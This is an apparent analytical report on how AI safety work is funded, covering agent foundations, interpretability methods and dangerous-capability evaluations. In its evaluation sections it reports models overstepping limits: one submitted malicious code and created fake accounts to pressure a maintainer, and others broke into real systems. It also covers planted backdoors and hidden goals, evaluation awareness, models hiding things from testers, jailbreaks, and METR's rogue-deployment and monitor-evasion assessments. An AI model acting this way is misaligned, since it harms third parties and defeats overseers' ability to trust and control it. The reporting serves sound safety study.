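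Open Philanthropy accepted much of this objection. Its 2021 draft quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that friendly and unfriendly AI would both have a reason to behave well in a controlled test. In 2025, Open Philanthropy wrote that many techniques that might make early transformative AI safe "seem likely to break down" as AI becomes more capable. It thought solving this would require fundamental research and a more principled theory of how AI systems behave. Yet entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence were among the three areas where it set a high bar for funding, because earlier attempts had not made clear progress.

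*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* makes the broader complaint that AI researchers once tried to develop a theory of how minds work but failed, and that most engineers now build enormous networks without trying to understand them. On this view, interpretability could help lay the foundation for a science of artificial minds but is far from being that science. The success of language models is then another reason to want theory, because people are building more powerful systems without understanding them.

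Experimenters can answer part of the objection by deliberately training a model to behave well until it sees a particular trigger and then misbehave. Open Philanthropy compared this to a challenge trial, in which doctors infect volunteers to test a vaccine. In some experiments the hidden behaviour survived standard safety training, and other researchers then made progress on detecting or removing it. These results can usefully show that a safety method fails, but they are weaker evidence that a method works, because a flaw that arises by itself may be harder to find than a planted one, and a more capable system may be better at hiding it.

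### Whether AI could finish the theory

The argument from short timelines assumes that people have to finish a theory before it becomes useful. Nesov rejected this assumption in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (April 2025). If AI systems can soon do alignment research, they could continue work that would take people decades. But they would need some direction, which people can give better on a subject they already partly understand. Without any theory to build on, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Nesov thought this applied especially to agent foundations and decision theory, because interpretability could more plausibly have practical uses before AI took over the research.

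This argument changes what a funder should expect from theorists. A clear statement of a problem, or a proof that one approach fails, could be worth funding even if nobody expects a usable method in time. Funders who expect AI to arrive soon can also accept this argument.

Charbel-Raphaël, a commenter, thought short timelines still made long-term research perhaps ten times less useful. Theory takes time away from work on existing models and policy, and if agent foundations is on the wrong track, an unfinished version could mislead the AI researchers. Charbel-Raphaël also suspected that theorists liked the argument because it justified what they were already doing. That may be fair, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is correct. The lost time is a more serious problem, because Nesov showed that unfinished theory could have some value but not that it has more value than the alternatives.

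Nikola Jurkovic warned that AI companies may control most of the AI systems that do research, and are unlikely to assign them to a subject that the companies' leaders do not respect. Theorists would then need to make their work credible to those leaders, or it might never get finished. John Wentworth replied that several companies compete closely and sell access to their models, so outsiders could use almost the best AI for their own research. Others doubted that this would last, because companies might keep most of their computing power for themselves or restrict access to their strongest models. If progress sped up, even a 90-day delay could leave outsiders far behind.

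People also might not be able to trust the results, because the AIs doing the research could themselves be misaligned and produce alignment theory that looks right but is wrong. A precise theory could help, since people can check a proof more easily than a vague argument. They would still have to judge whether the theorem described the system they were worried about, which was also the hardest part of judging MIRI's work in 2016.

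Open Philanthropy had similarly suggested, in a footnote to its 2025 call, that AI assistants could automate fundamental safety research if AI advanced quickly, and that work done now could lay the groundwork. It used this to justify early research on predicting how AI systems will behave, but kept the high bar for research on agency.

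## How interpretability grew and what its funders expected

Funders hoped interpretability would let people detect a model's hidden goals, audit it before release and find out why it had failed. Most of the money arrived before anyone had shown that interpretability could do these things for a large model. The most popular method did badly in practical tests in 2025. A newer method has helped Anthropic trace some strange behaviour to its cause, but the method's output contains many false statements.

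### The hope in 2021

Chris Olah's contribution to Open Philanthropy's 2021 request for proposals is the clearest early statement of what interpretability was for. Olah hoped to use it to catch failures that nobody had thought to test for, as well as a "treacherous turn", in which a model deliberately behaves well only during training.

In Olah's fictional example of a big success, researchers discover that one group of neurons, making up 0.1% of a language model, does all its social reasoning. Any attempt to mislead people would have to show up there, so an auditor could check only that part.

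Some evidence suggested that this kind of audit could find things nobody was looking for. Researchers who examined CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images and text, found neurons related to mental health, physical disability, pregnancy and parental status. Most work on bias in AI had looked only at a few categories such as race and gender.

But the largest piece of a network that anyone had reverse-engineered had only about 50,000 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-3 had 175 billion, or 3.5 million times as many. Olah hoped that regularities would make larger networks easier to explain. In image models, for example, many neurons detect the same shape at different angles, and recognising this can make part of the network up to 50 times simpler. Even if all of GPT-3 could have been simplified that much, the difference in scale would still have been 70,000-fold.

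Neurons that respond to several unrelated things were another obstacle. An auditor who sees a "female" neuron excite a "nurse" neuron and inhibit a "doctor" neuron has probably found bias, but it is hard to tell what it means when a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron.

Olah wrote that nobody fully understood any non-trivial neural network, and that explaining one completely might make society "much more willing to invest" in this research. The investment came without such an explanation. Mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, according to the introduction to Rob Wiblin's 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the project was probably dead.

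### Company teams, grants and venture capital

AI companies employ many of the researchers who work on the largest models. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists interpretability as one of 13 safety teams at Anthropic, under Olah, and as part of OpenAI's Safety Systems group. Google DeepMind also has an interpretability team. The review puts all safety staff at less than 5% of the workforce at each of five large AI companies, and interpretability researchers are only some of those staff.

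None of the three companies appears to publish the size of its interpretability team, but author lists give a rough idea. Anthropic's main interpretability paper of May 2026 has twenty authors, some of them from other teams, and a major Google DeepMind report from 2025 has eight. The *Shallow review* estimates that one branch of the field, which applies simple interpretability tools to immediate safety problems, has 30–60 full-time-equivalent staff across all employers.

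Grants to universities and nonprofits are much smaller than the largest private investments. Open Philanthropy gave Atticus Geiger's group $737,000 for two years, which by McAleese's estimate is less than one Anthropic employee would cost over that time. But the grant also supported teaching and mentoring, which companies have less reason to fund.

Venture investors have put $207 million into a single company, Goodfire, over three rounds, about 45 times the $4.59 million in the four Open Philanthropy grants discussed earlier. Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire* dates the startup's founding to June 2024 and its first round, of $7 million, to that August. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, from April 2025, names Anthropic among the investors. Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026.

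These sums are not directly comparable, because much of the investors' money pays for developing and selling a product. The Series A was partly for Ember, a platform Goodfire was building with its customers. A customer might pay for such tools because they make a model more reliable or easier to adapt, whether or not they reveal hidden goals.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

For several years, interpretability researchers put much of their effort into sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to split a model's internal activity into many separate features that people can try to name. The substitute network Anthropic used to explain the "Dallas" answer is closely related.

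The method is meant to solve the problem of neurons with several meanings. According to one theory, a model needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those patterns:

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations, the lists of numbers that its neurons produce.
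2. An encoder converts each list into a score for every feature. Most scores should be zero.
3. A decoder multiplies each feature's pattern by its score and adds up the results to rebuild the original list.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the rebuilt list accurate while keeping the scores low.
5. People, or another language model, read the passages that give a feature its highest scores and choose a name for it.

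Imagine a model with only two neurons and three concepts. The pattern for cats is (1, 0), the pattern for invoices is (0, 1), and the pattern for Paris is (0.6, 0.8). On one sentence, the neurons produce (3, 4). A common version of the method minimises

squared error + λ × (sum of the scores),

where λ is a number that researchers choose. There are two simple ways to rebuild (3, 4) exactly. With λ = 0.1, they compare as follows:

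| Description | Rebuilt list | Squared error | Sum of scores | Total to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats 3, invoices 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Paris 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |

Training favours the second description because its total is lower. This is correct if the sentence was about Paris. But a sentence about both cats and invoices could produce the same two numbers, and training would still favour Paris. The method searches for a short description of the activity, which may not be how the model represents it.

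*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, tested the method on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Reconstructing activations well is therefore weak evidence that the features are real. Most of the investment in the method came before this test.

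### Scaling up, and a model with a planted goal

In May 2024 Anthropic reported that it had extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. One feature responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. When researchers raised its activation far above normal, the model said that it was the bridge. Other features were associated with deception and with security flaws in code.

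This was a great advance on the 50,000 parameters of 2021, and it partly answered the objection that the research would never work on large models. It did not show that an auditor could use these features to find a dangerous model. Goodfire raised its first $7 million three months later, so that money followed encouraging evidence about scale but not about safety.

Anthropic came closer to testing Olah's idea in 2025, when it trained a model to have a hidden goal and had auditors look for it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic made this model from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model's hidden goal was to do whatever it expected would score highly with reward models, separate programs that developers often use in training to score a model's answers in place of human raters.

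Anthropic trained this goal into the model in two stages. First, it trained the model on invented documents about a fake University of Oxford study that listed 52 biases all reward models supposedly shared. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. Anthropic then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditor who noticed chocolate in strange recipes still had to work out the goal behind it.

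Auditors could succeed with the help of sparse autoencoders, which was encouraging for anyone who hoped to use them before a release. The result looked less impressive after a follow-up experiment, in which AI agents acting as auditors succeeded if the sparse autoencoder had been trained on data that included the fake Oxford documents and failed if it had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raised the concern that sparse autoencoders may work mainly as a complicated way of searching the training data for incriminating passages.

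That can still be useful, because a company has its own training data. But an auditor could search the data directly, and a real model might acquire a bad goal even if no training document describes it.

### Google DeepMind's negative result

In March 2025, the month Anthropic published its audit, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test with a clearer standard of success. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would eventually help with ambitious tasks such as detecting deception, they should already do something useful that simpler methods could not.

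Smith and colleagues used Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with about nine billion parameters, to compare two ways of detecting whether a user was asking for something harmful. One was a linear probe, which learns a weight for every number in the model's activity and adds up the weighted numbers. The other used only one or a few features from a sparse autoencoder.

Smith and colleagues expected a linear probe to do well on prompts like those it was trained on, because it learns from labelled examples. They thought features might do better on unfamiliar prompts, because accidental patterns should be less likely to mislead a detector based on a few real concepts. They therefore trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. The test prompts included jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety rules) that the detectors had never seen. Some prompts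 contained harmful text but made a harmless request, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

The linear probes were almost perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector with a single feature could not even learn the training examples. About 20 features were enough for prompts similar to the training set, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the sparse autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse on activity that the sparse autoencoder had rebuilt than on the original, which suggests that the autoencoder was discarding information the task needed.

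The comparison was slightly unfair to sparse autoencoders, because they had helped the team notice accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as some prompts ending in brackets. The team removed these differences, which might otherwise have misled the linear probes.

Smith and colleagues said their result alone would not have been enough to change direction, but other groups had also been disappointed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple methods could match several apparent successes of sparse autoencoders, including detecting accidental patterns in data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results kept disappearing once the team looked harder for a strong simple method to compare them with. The Smith and Kantamneni studies are not fully independent, because Nanda and Senthooran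 Rajamanoharan worked on each. But both had hoped for the opposite result, so bias against the method is an unlikely explanation.

Google DeepMind responded to the evidence by giving basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and less staff time, and Smith and colleagues speculated that the field was "over-invested" in them. Venture capital investors did not visibly react. Goodfire raised $50 million the next month and $150 million less than a year later. Investors had probably negotiated most of the first deal before March, and Goodfire was selling more than sparse autoencoders. But anyone who had invested in interpretability mainly because of the features found in 2024 had a reason to reconsider before the second round.

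### The pragmatic turn

By December 2025, Google DeepMind's team had abandoned complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) called on other researchers in companies and universities to join them in starting with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then choosing a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that indicates progress on that problem.

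*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also recommends trying the simplest methods first: asking the model, reading its written reasoning, training probes, and steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activity to change its behaviour. It recommends inventing a more complicated method only after these have failed. Researchers could still explore out of curiosity, but with a time limit and a proxy task at the end to check their findings.

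In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness as an example. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In research on a Claude Sonnet model, simple steering worked better against this problem than more complex methods.

This approach makes it easier for a funder to see whether a project is working, and it brings interpretability closer to evaluations. It also gives up much of what Olah proposed in 2021. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to the change but admits its appeal. It describes the older research as slow work, done in the hope that real understanding would eventually prove useful in ways nobody could specify in advance, which is hard to argue for when people expect powerful AI soon.

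MIRI had defended agent foundations in a similar way, and Open Philanthropy had been sceptical. Interpretability researchers, however, can check some of their ideas on existing networks, as Google DeepMind did, and change direction when a method fails. But a proxy task may favour tools that work on today's models over ideas that would matter for much more capable ones.

### Natural language autoencoders

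In May 2026 Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder, a method that replaces the long list of features with ordinary text. It consists of two altered copies of the model under study. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction.

The two copies could, in principle, invent a private code. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained them on summaries of text, so that they started with readable English. The researchers later checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. The second copy's accuracy fell only slightly, when it should have fallen much more if the exact wording had carried hidden information.

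They measured accuracy as

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation).

A score of 0 means the descriptions are no better than a constant guess, and 1 means a perfect copy. The score rose from about 0.3–0.4 after the summaries to 0.6–0.8 after full training.

The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, as if the user's first language were really Russian. The researchers therefore suspected that in some training examples, someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

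Anthropic also used the method to look for evaluation awareness that a model did not express. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of it on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, and in less than 1% of real conversations with users who had agreed to share their data. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, the figure was 16%, though Claude never mentioned a test in its answers.

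These percentages are useful for comparing situations, but they don't estimate how often the model recognised a test. The researchers examined 50 randomly chosen positions in each response and counted the response if any of them showed awareness. On a simulated blackmail test, this method missed cases in which the model had openly written that it suspected a test. The measure generally fell when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, as it should if it tracks something real.

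Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents audit the model with the planted goal, without access to the data that had created the goal. Agents with a natural language autoencoder found the goal in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the experiment. They revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

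The new method improved results on a hard version of the task, but the auditors still failed at least 85% of the time. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, ordinary search worked well and the new method added nothing. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to credit evidence from inside the model, which earlier rules had undervalued. That change was reasonable, but it probably helped the new method more than ordinary search.

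A more basic weakness is that the descriptions often contain invented details. Given a text about Korean history, a description may name a king whom the text never mentions. Readers can check that claim against the text, but they have no similar way to check a claim about what the model was secretly doing. Anthropic therefore relies on themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them with other methods. The method also takes a lot of computation because it writes hundreds of tokens for each activation it describes, so Anthropic considers it impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

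Anthropic funded this research itself. It had set up its interpretability team years earlier, and the largest investment in Goodfire came three months before publication, so neither was a response to these results. Subhash Kantamneni, one of the paper's three joint first authors, had led the critical study of sparse autoencoders in 2025, so at least one researcher who had documented that method's weaknesses went on to work on a replacement.

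### OpenAI's interest in Goodfire

OpenAI emerged as a possible buyer of Goodfire in November 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, had spoken several times with the startup that summer. At the time of the talks, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The price under discussion was more than four times Goodfire's valuation in February.

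The sale did not happen, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that Goodfire refused because it thought it could be more valuable in another role. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would assess its models and safeguards. Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI, monitoring training runs and looking for the causes of problems. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, but welcomed the extra help.

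The breaches seem to have created OpenAI's demand for interpretability. OpenAI had a failure it could not explain and went to Goodfire, which promised explanations. It was responding to evidence that the problem is serious, not to evidence that Goodfire can solve it. Altman may also have been attracted by the idea that neural networks could be easier to understand than most people think. Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, has argued this, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman was especially interested in his work.

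### Whether interpretability has made AI safer

Critics can make a strong case that the field has done little to improve safety for its size. Its most popular method performed worse than a simple probe on a practical task. Its best-known audit involved a goal that Anthropic itself had planted. In 2025, after four years of funding, Open Philanthropy still described real-world applications as limited. Nanda has conceded part of this, and said in the 80,000 Hours interview that probes are "a really simple, really boring technique" that works.

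Nanda replies that complete understanding was the wrong standard. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying that he sees no realistic way to understand a model well enough to give robust guarantees, but that the field has already achieved things that are "genuinely useful for safety". He wants several imperfect methods that each add some confidence. If these methods show that today's systems are not sabotaging people's work, those systems might help make the next generation safer.

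How convincing this is depends partly on whether probes count as a success for interpretability. Probes read a model's internal activity, and Smith and colleagues thought developers could already use them for cheap monitoring of unsafe behaviour. But probes do not explain how a network works, and researchers could have built them without millions of named features. Funders who wanted better monitoring have therefore received something useful, while those who hoped to read a network like computer code have received much less.

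The defence is strongest for the third of the original hopes, understanding failures. Anthropic's discovery of the faulty translations is one example. In September 2026 the research institute Ai2 described another, in which Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour in a language model to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes that kept the model's broader improvements. Outsiders could do this because Ai2 publishes its training data and methods.

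However, using interpretability to change models may make it less reliable for checking them. Longterm Wiki describes a dispute among safety researchers about Goodfire's plan to use its tools during training. If developers train a model until a detector stops finding signs of deception, the model may become honest, or its deception may take a form that the detector misses, and the detector would give the same reading in both cases. Developers could reduce this risk by using some detectors only for audits, but a company that sells interpretability as a way to improve models has a commercial reason to use its best tools in training.

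## How dangerous-capability evaluations became a funded field

Since 2023, AI companies have promised to add safeguards once their models reach certain levels of ability, and lawmakers have imposed related duties. Someone has to measure whether a model has reached those levels, so evaluators, unlike most researchers in agent foundations and interpretability, had people waiting for their results. Governments, philanthropists and AI companies now pay for this work. Some results have led to stronger safeguards, but newer models often recognise when they are being tested, which makes a good result less reassuring.

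### How thresholds created demand for tests

The idea of tying safeguards to measurements came partly from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI agents. METR prototyped an approach in which developers plan safeguards in advance and add them as tests find new abilities. Many developers have since adopted policies based on it. METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano had founded after advising Open Philanthropy on MIRI's research. The team became a separate nonprofit in December 2023.

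A frontier safety framework is a company policy that names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold for it, and lists the safeguards required for a model above the threshold. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. A company that wants to release a model without these safeguards needs evidence that the model is below the threshold, and it needs new evidence for each new model.

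Companies may also need an early-warning threshold, because a model can improve between tests. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can finish projects that take an expert 100 hours, the length of project it can finish doubles every four months, and the company tests it just as often. The warning has to come at 50 hours, since a model just below that level could reach 100 hours by the next test. If the test might also understate the length of project the model can finish by half, the threshold has to drop to 25 hours. A company has to test more often or add safeguards earlier when models improve faster or tests are less reliable.

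Laws also add to the demand for evaluations. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. It presumes that a model belongs in this class based on the computing used to train it (more than 10^25 calculations) rather than its measured abilities. The European AI Office, which oversees these rules, pays METR for technical help in assessing the risk that people lose control of AI. METR describes this contract as a small part of its income.

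Agent foundations had no comparable customer, because a company could not use a theorem about ideal reasoners to decide whether its next model needed stronger security. Olah had wanted to use interpretability for audits, but in 2023 the methods did not yet work on large commercial models.

### From a threat to a decision

AISI's cyber tests illustrate the steps between a threat and a decision. The threat is that a criminal or hostile state uses a model to take over a company's network. AISI turned this threat into a task by building a simulated network called "The Last Ones".

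The score is the share of attempts that succeed. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker can try more than once. At a success rate of 30%, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. At 7%, it is 52%. Both rates are alarming if nobody notices the failed attempts, so a more precise score might not change the decision.

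The developer then decides what to do. Anthropic's own tests had also found large gains in Mythos Preview's hacking ability, and in April 2026 the company chose to give the model only to a limited group of organisations for defensive work. It later released other models, such as Fable 5, to the public with safeguards against cyber misuse.

The tests themselves now carry risks. In July 2026 AISI asked a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, because a real attacker would have it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) found that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake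 accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

After this, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By the start of October, it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests in real time and reassessed how it designs them, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Several of its teams worked on the changes with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and AISI then resumed most of its testing.

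Anthropic found four other incidents, all in evaluations that one outside partner had built. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given Claude access to the open internet, and Claude broke into real systems. To look for more cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found no others as serious. Evaluators now have to pay for isolation and monitoring as well as for tasks and computing power.

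### Who supplies the tests and who pays

METR gets most of its money from donors. Its first large sum came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. It also lists as donors Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and AISI, which is itself an evaluator. METR does not name Coefficient Giving, but says it has many other donors.

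Two charity-data sites give rough figures for METR's size. Impala Digital's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC* lists a 2025 operating budget of about $8.2 million, while GiveRadar's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research* lists annual revenue of $14 million. Both can be right, because charities often receive money before they spend it. The budget figure is slightly more than MIRI spent in 2025.

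METR's website lists 25 technical and seven operations staff. One of them is Ajeya Cotra, who argued for alignment research on real language models while at Open Philanthropy. METR's Beth Barnes explained that the organisation has to compete with AI companies for staff because it needs people who understand the latest safety research and might otherwise work at those companies.

Open Philanthropy's evaluation grants made up 68% of its technical funding in the 2024 count, and they came mostly from its request for proposals on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing many models. A dangerous-capability evaluation may use one, but it also needs a threat scenario and a judgement about what score would be dangerous.

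Coefficient Giving has since spent more on measuring AI progress in general. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, nearly three times METR's entire 2025 budget. This is almost exactly a third of the $68 million Coefficient Giving committed to Epoch over three years, so it is probably the first year's payment. Epoch and METR jointly made a benchmark in which AI agents recreate complex programs without seeing the original code.

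Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropies in late 2023. It had just over $10 million, enough to run METR for about 15 months at its 2025 budget. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals, who together received over $5 million. One of them, Apollo Research, studies scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, and received its grant for monitors that look for scheming in AI agents without examining their internal workings.

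The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, founded by the same four companies, took over, so an industry body now decides which outside researchers receive the remaining money.

Governments have announced larger sums, though the totals cover different periods and do not all go to evaluations:

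| Supplier | Published money | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's AISI | £100 million for the taskforce it grew from | No fixed period |
| US institute | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 | One year only |
| Canadian institute | C$50 million over five years | C$10 million |
| Australian institute | A$29.9 million over four years | About A$7.5 million |
| METR | About $8.2 million budget in 2025 | One year only |
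| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million since late 2023 | No fixed period |

In US dollars, the Canadian and Australian averages are both below METR's budget. AISI is much larger, with more than 100 technical staff, and had studied more than 30 advanced systems in two years by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The smaller institutes can save money by sharing methods, and in May 2026 AISI agreed to exchange research findings and good practice with its Australian counterpart. The US institute, part of the standards agency NIST, changed its name to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

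### What companies let evaluators see

METR does not accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use a significant amount of free access to the companies' models, and it needs their permission to examine unreleased ones.

With that permission, METR can study risks that no test of a public model would reveal. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed the threat of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR asked whether the agents could start one, whether they might try, and whether the company would stop them.

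METR tested ability with several benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It assessed motive by collecting incidents in which agents had deceived people or exceeded their instructions. To test the safeguards, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for weeks, posing as a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes.

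METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It thought repeated assessments of a whole company were more promising than the usual practice of assessing a single model at release.

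Anthropic extended this kind of access in October 2026, when it gave six METR employees equipment and desks in its offices but kept the right to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared such evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

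In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would normally have to withdraw from an audit.

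METR's first reports from the arrangement partly answer this criticism. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. An evaluator under Anthropic's control would probably not have published the second finding.

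Readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning, however. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but the public still has to trust METR's judgement and Anthropic's choice of what to redact.

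### Whether results change what companies do

Thomas Barnes, who made the 2024 grant count, doubted that so much spending on evaluations was wise. Barnes separated research that aims to make AI safer now from "investment", which helps only through what other people do later. Barnes put interpretability and theory in the first group and evaluations in the second. Barnes worried that evaluators would help the world understand very well when dangerous systems appear but would not prevent anyone from building them, and that nobody would act once the systems existed.

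Max Nadeau, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, agreed that evaluations do not create new ways to make AI safer. But he thought that results and trends could make people more willing to put work and money into safeguards. On this view, an evaluation can matter as much as a new safety technique, because a company may know how to build a safeguard but not bother to use it.

At least two decisions since then support Nadeau. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used before, because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this, but it had already written down what it would do if it could not rule out the risk. Anthropic went further in 2026 when it restricted Mythos Preview, which most potential customers did not get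 at all.

Both decisions relied heavily on Anthropic's own testing, so they support the claim that evaluations work more than the claim that outside evaluators are needed. The best evidence for outside testers comes from jailbreak testing. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's testers took minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules and several hours, about 40 times as long, to find one for a later generation. AISI works with companies to strengthen their safeguards, so its results probably helped. But companies also had commercial and legal reasons to improve, and every system AISI tested could still be bypassed.

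Other results have had less visible effect. In its October assessment, METR concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took this as a sign that AI might be less than a year from fully improving itself, and thought the likely outcome was terrible. Anthropic did not hold back its next model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Six days after METR's assessment appeared, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, was reviewing the model's system card, the document of test results that a developer publishes with a model.

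The release did not go against METR's advice, since METR had judged the risk from the July models to be low. But METR published its view on the early-warning threshold 113 days after the date of those models. If abilities double every four months, as in the earlier example, they would have nearly doubled by then, and a warning that was right in July would have come too late to be useful.

OpenAI also published worrying results in September 2026, including cases in which models fabricated information or hid things from testers. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, reports that OpenAI doubted the industry could responsibly keep expanding AI at full speed for much longer. This is evidence that results can change what a company says about the risks. It is weaker evidence about what the company will do, because OpenAI did not say when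 it would slow down or what result would make it do so.

Barnes was therefore too pessimistic in expecting no action. Companies have changed safeguards and delayed general access in response to results, mostly when they had a remedy ready and had committed to using it. The other half of the argument has been more accurate, since no test in these cases stopped a developer from building a model. Developers usually run the most important tests on models they have already trained.

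### When models recognise the test

Evaluation awareness makes a safe result harder to interpret. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is unsafe. A safe model passes the test 95% of the time, and an unsafe one 20% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is unsafe drops to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 2.3%.

If an unsafe model can recognise the test and pass it 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the model is unsafe only to 9.5%. The evaluation costs the same, but the buyer learns almost nothing from a pass.

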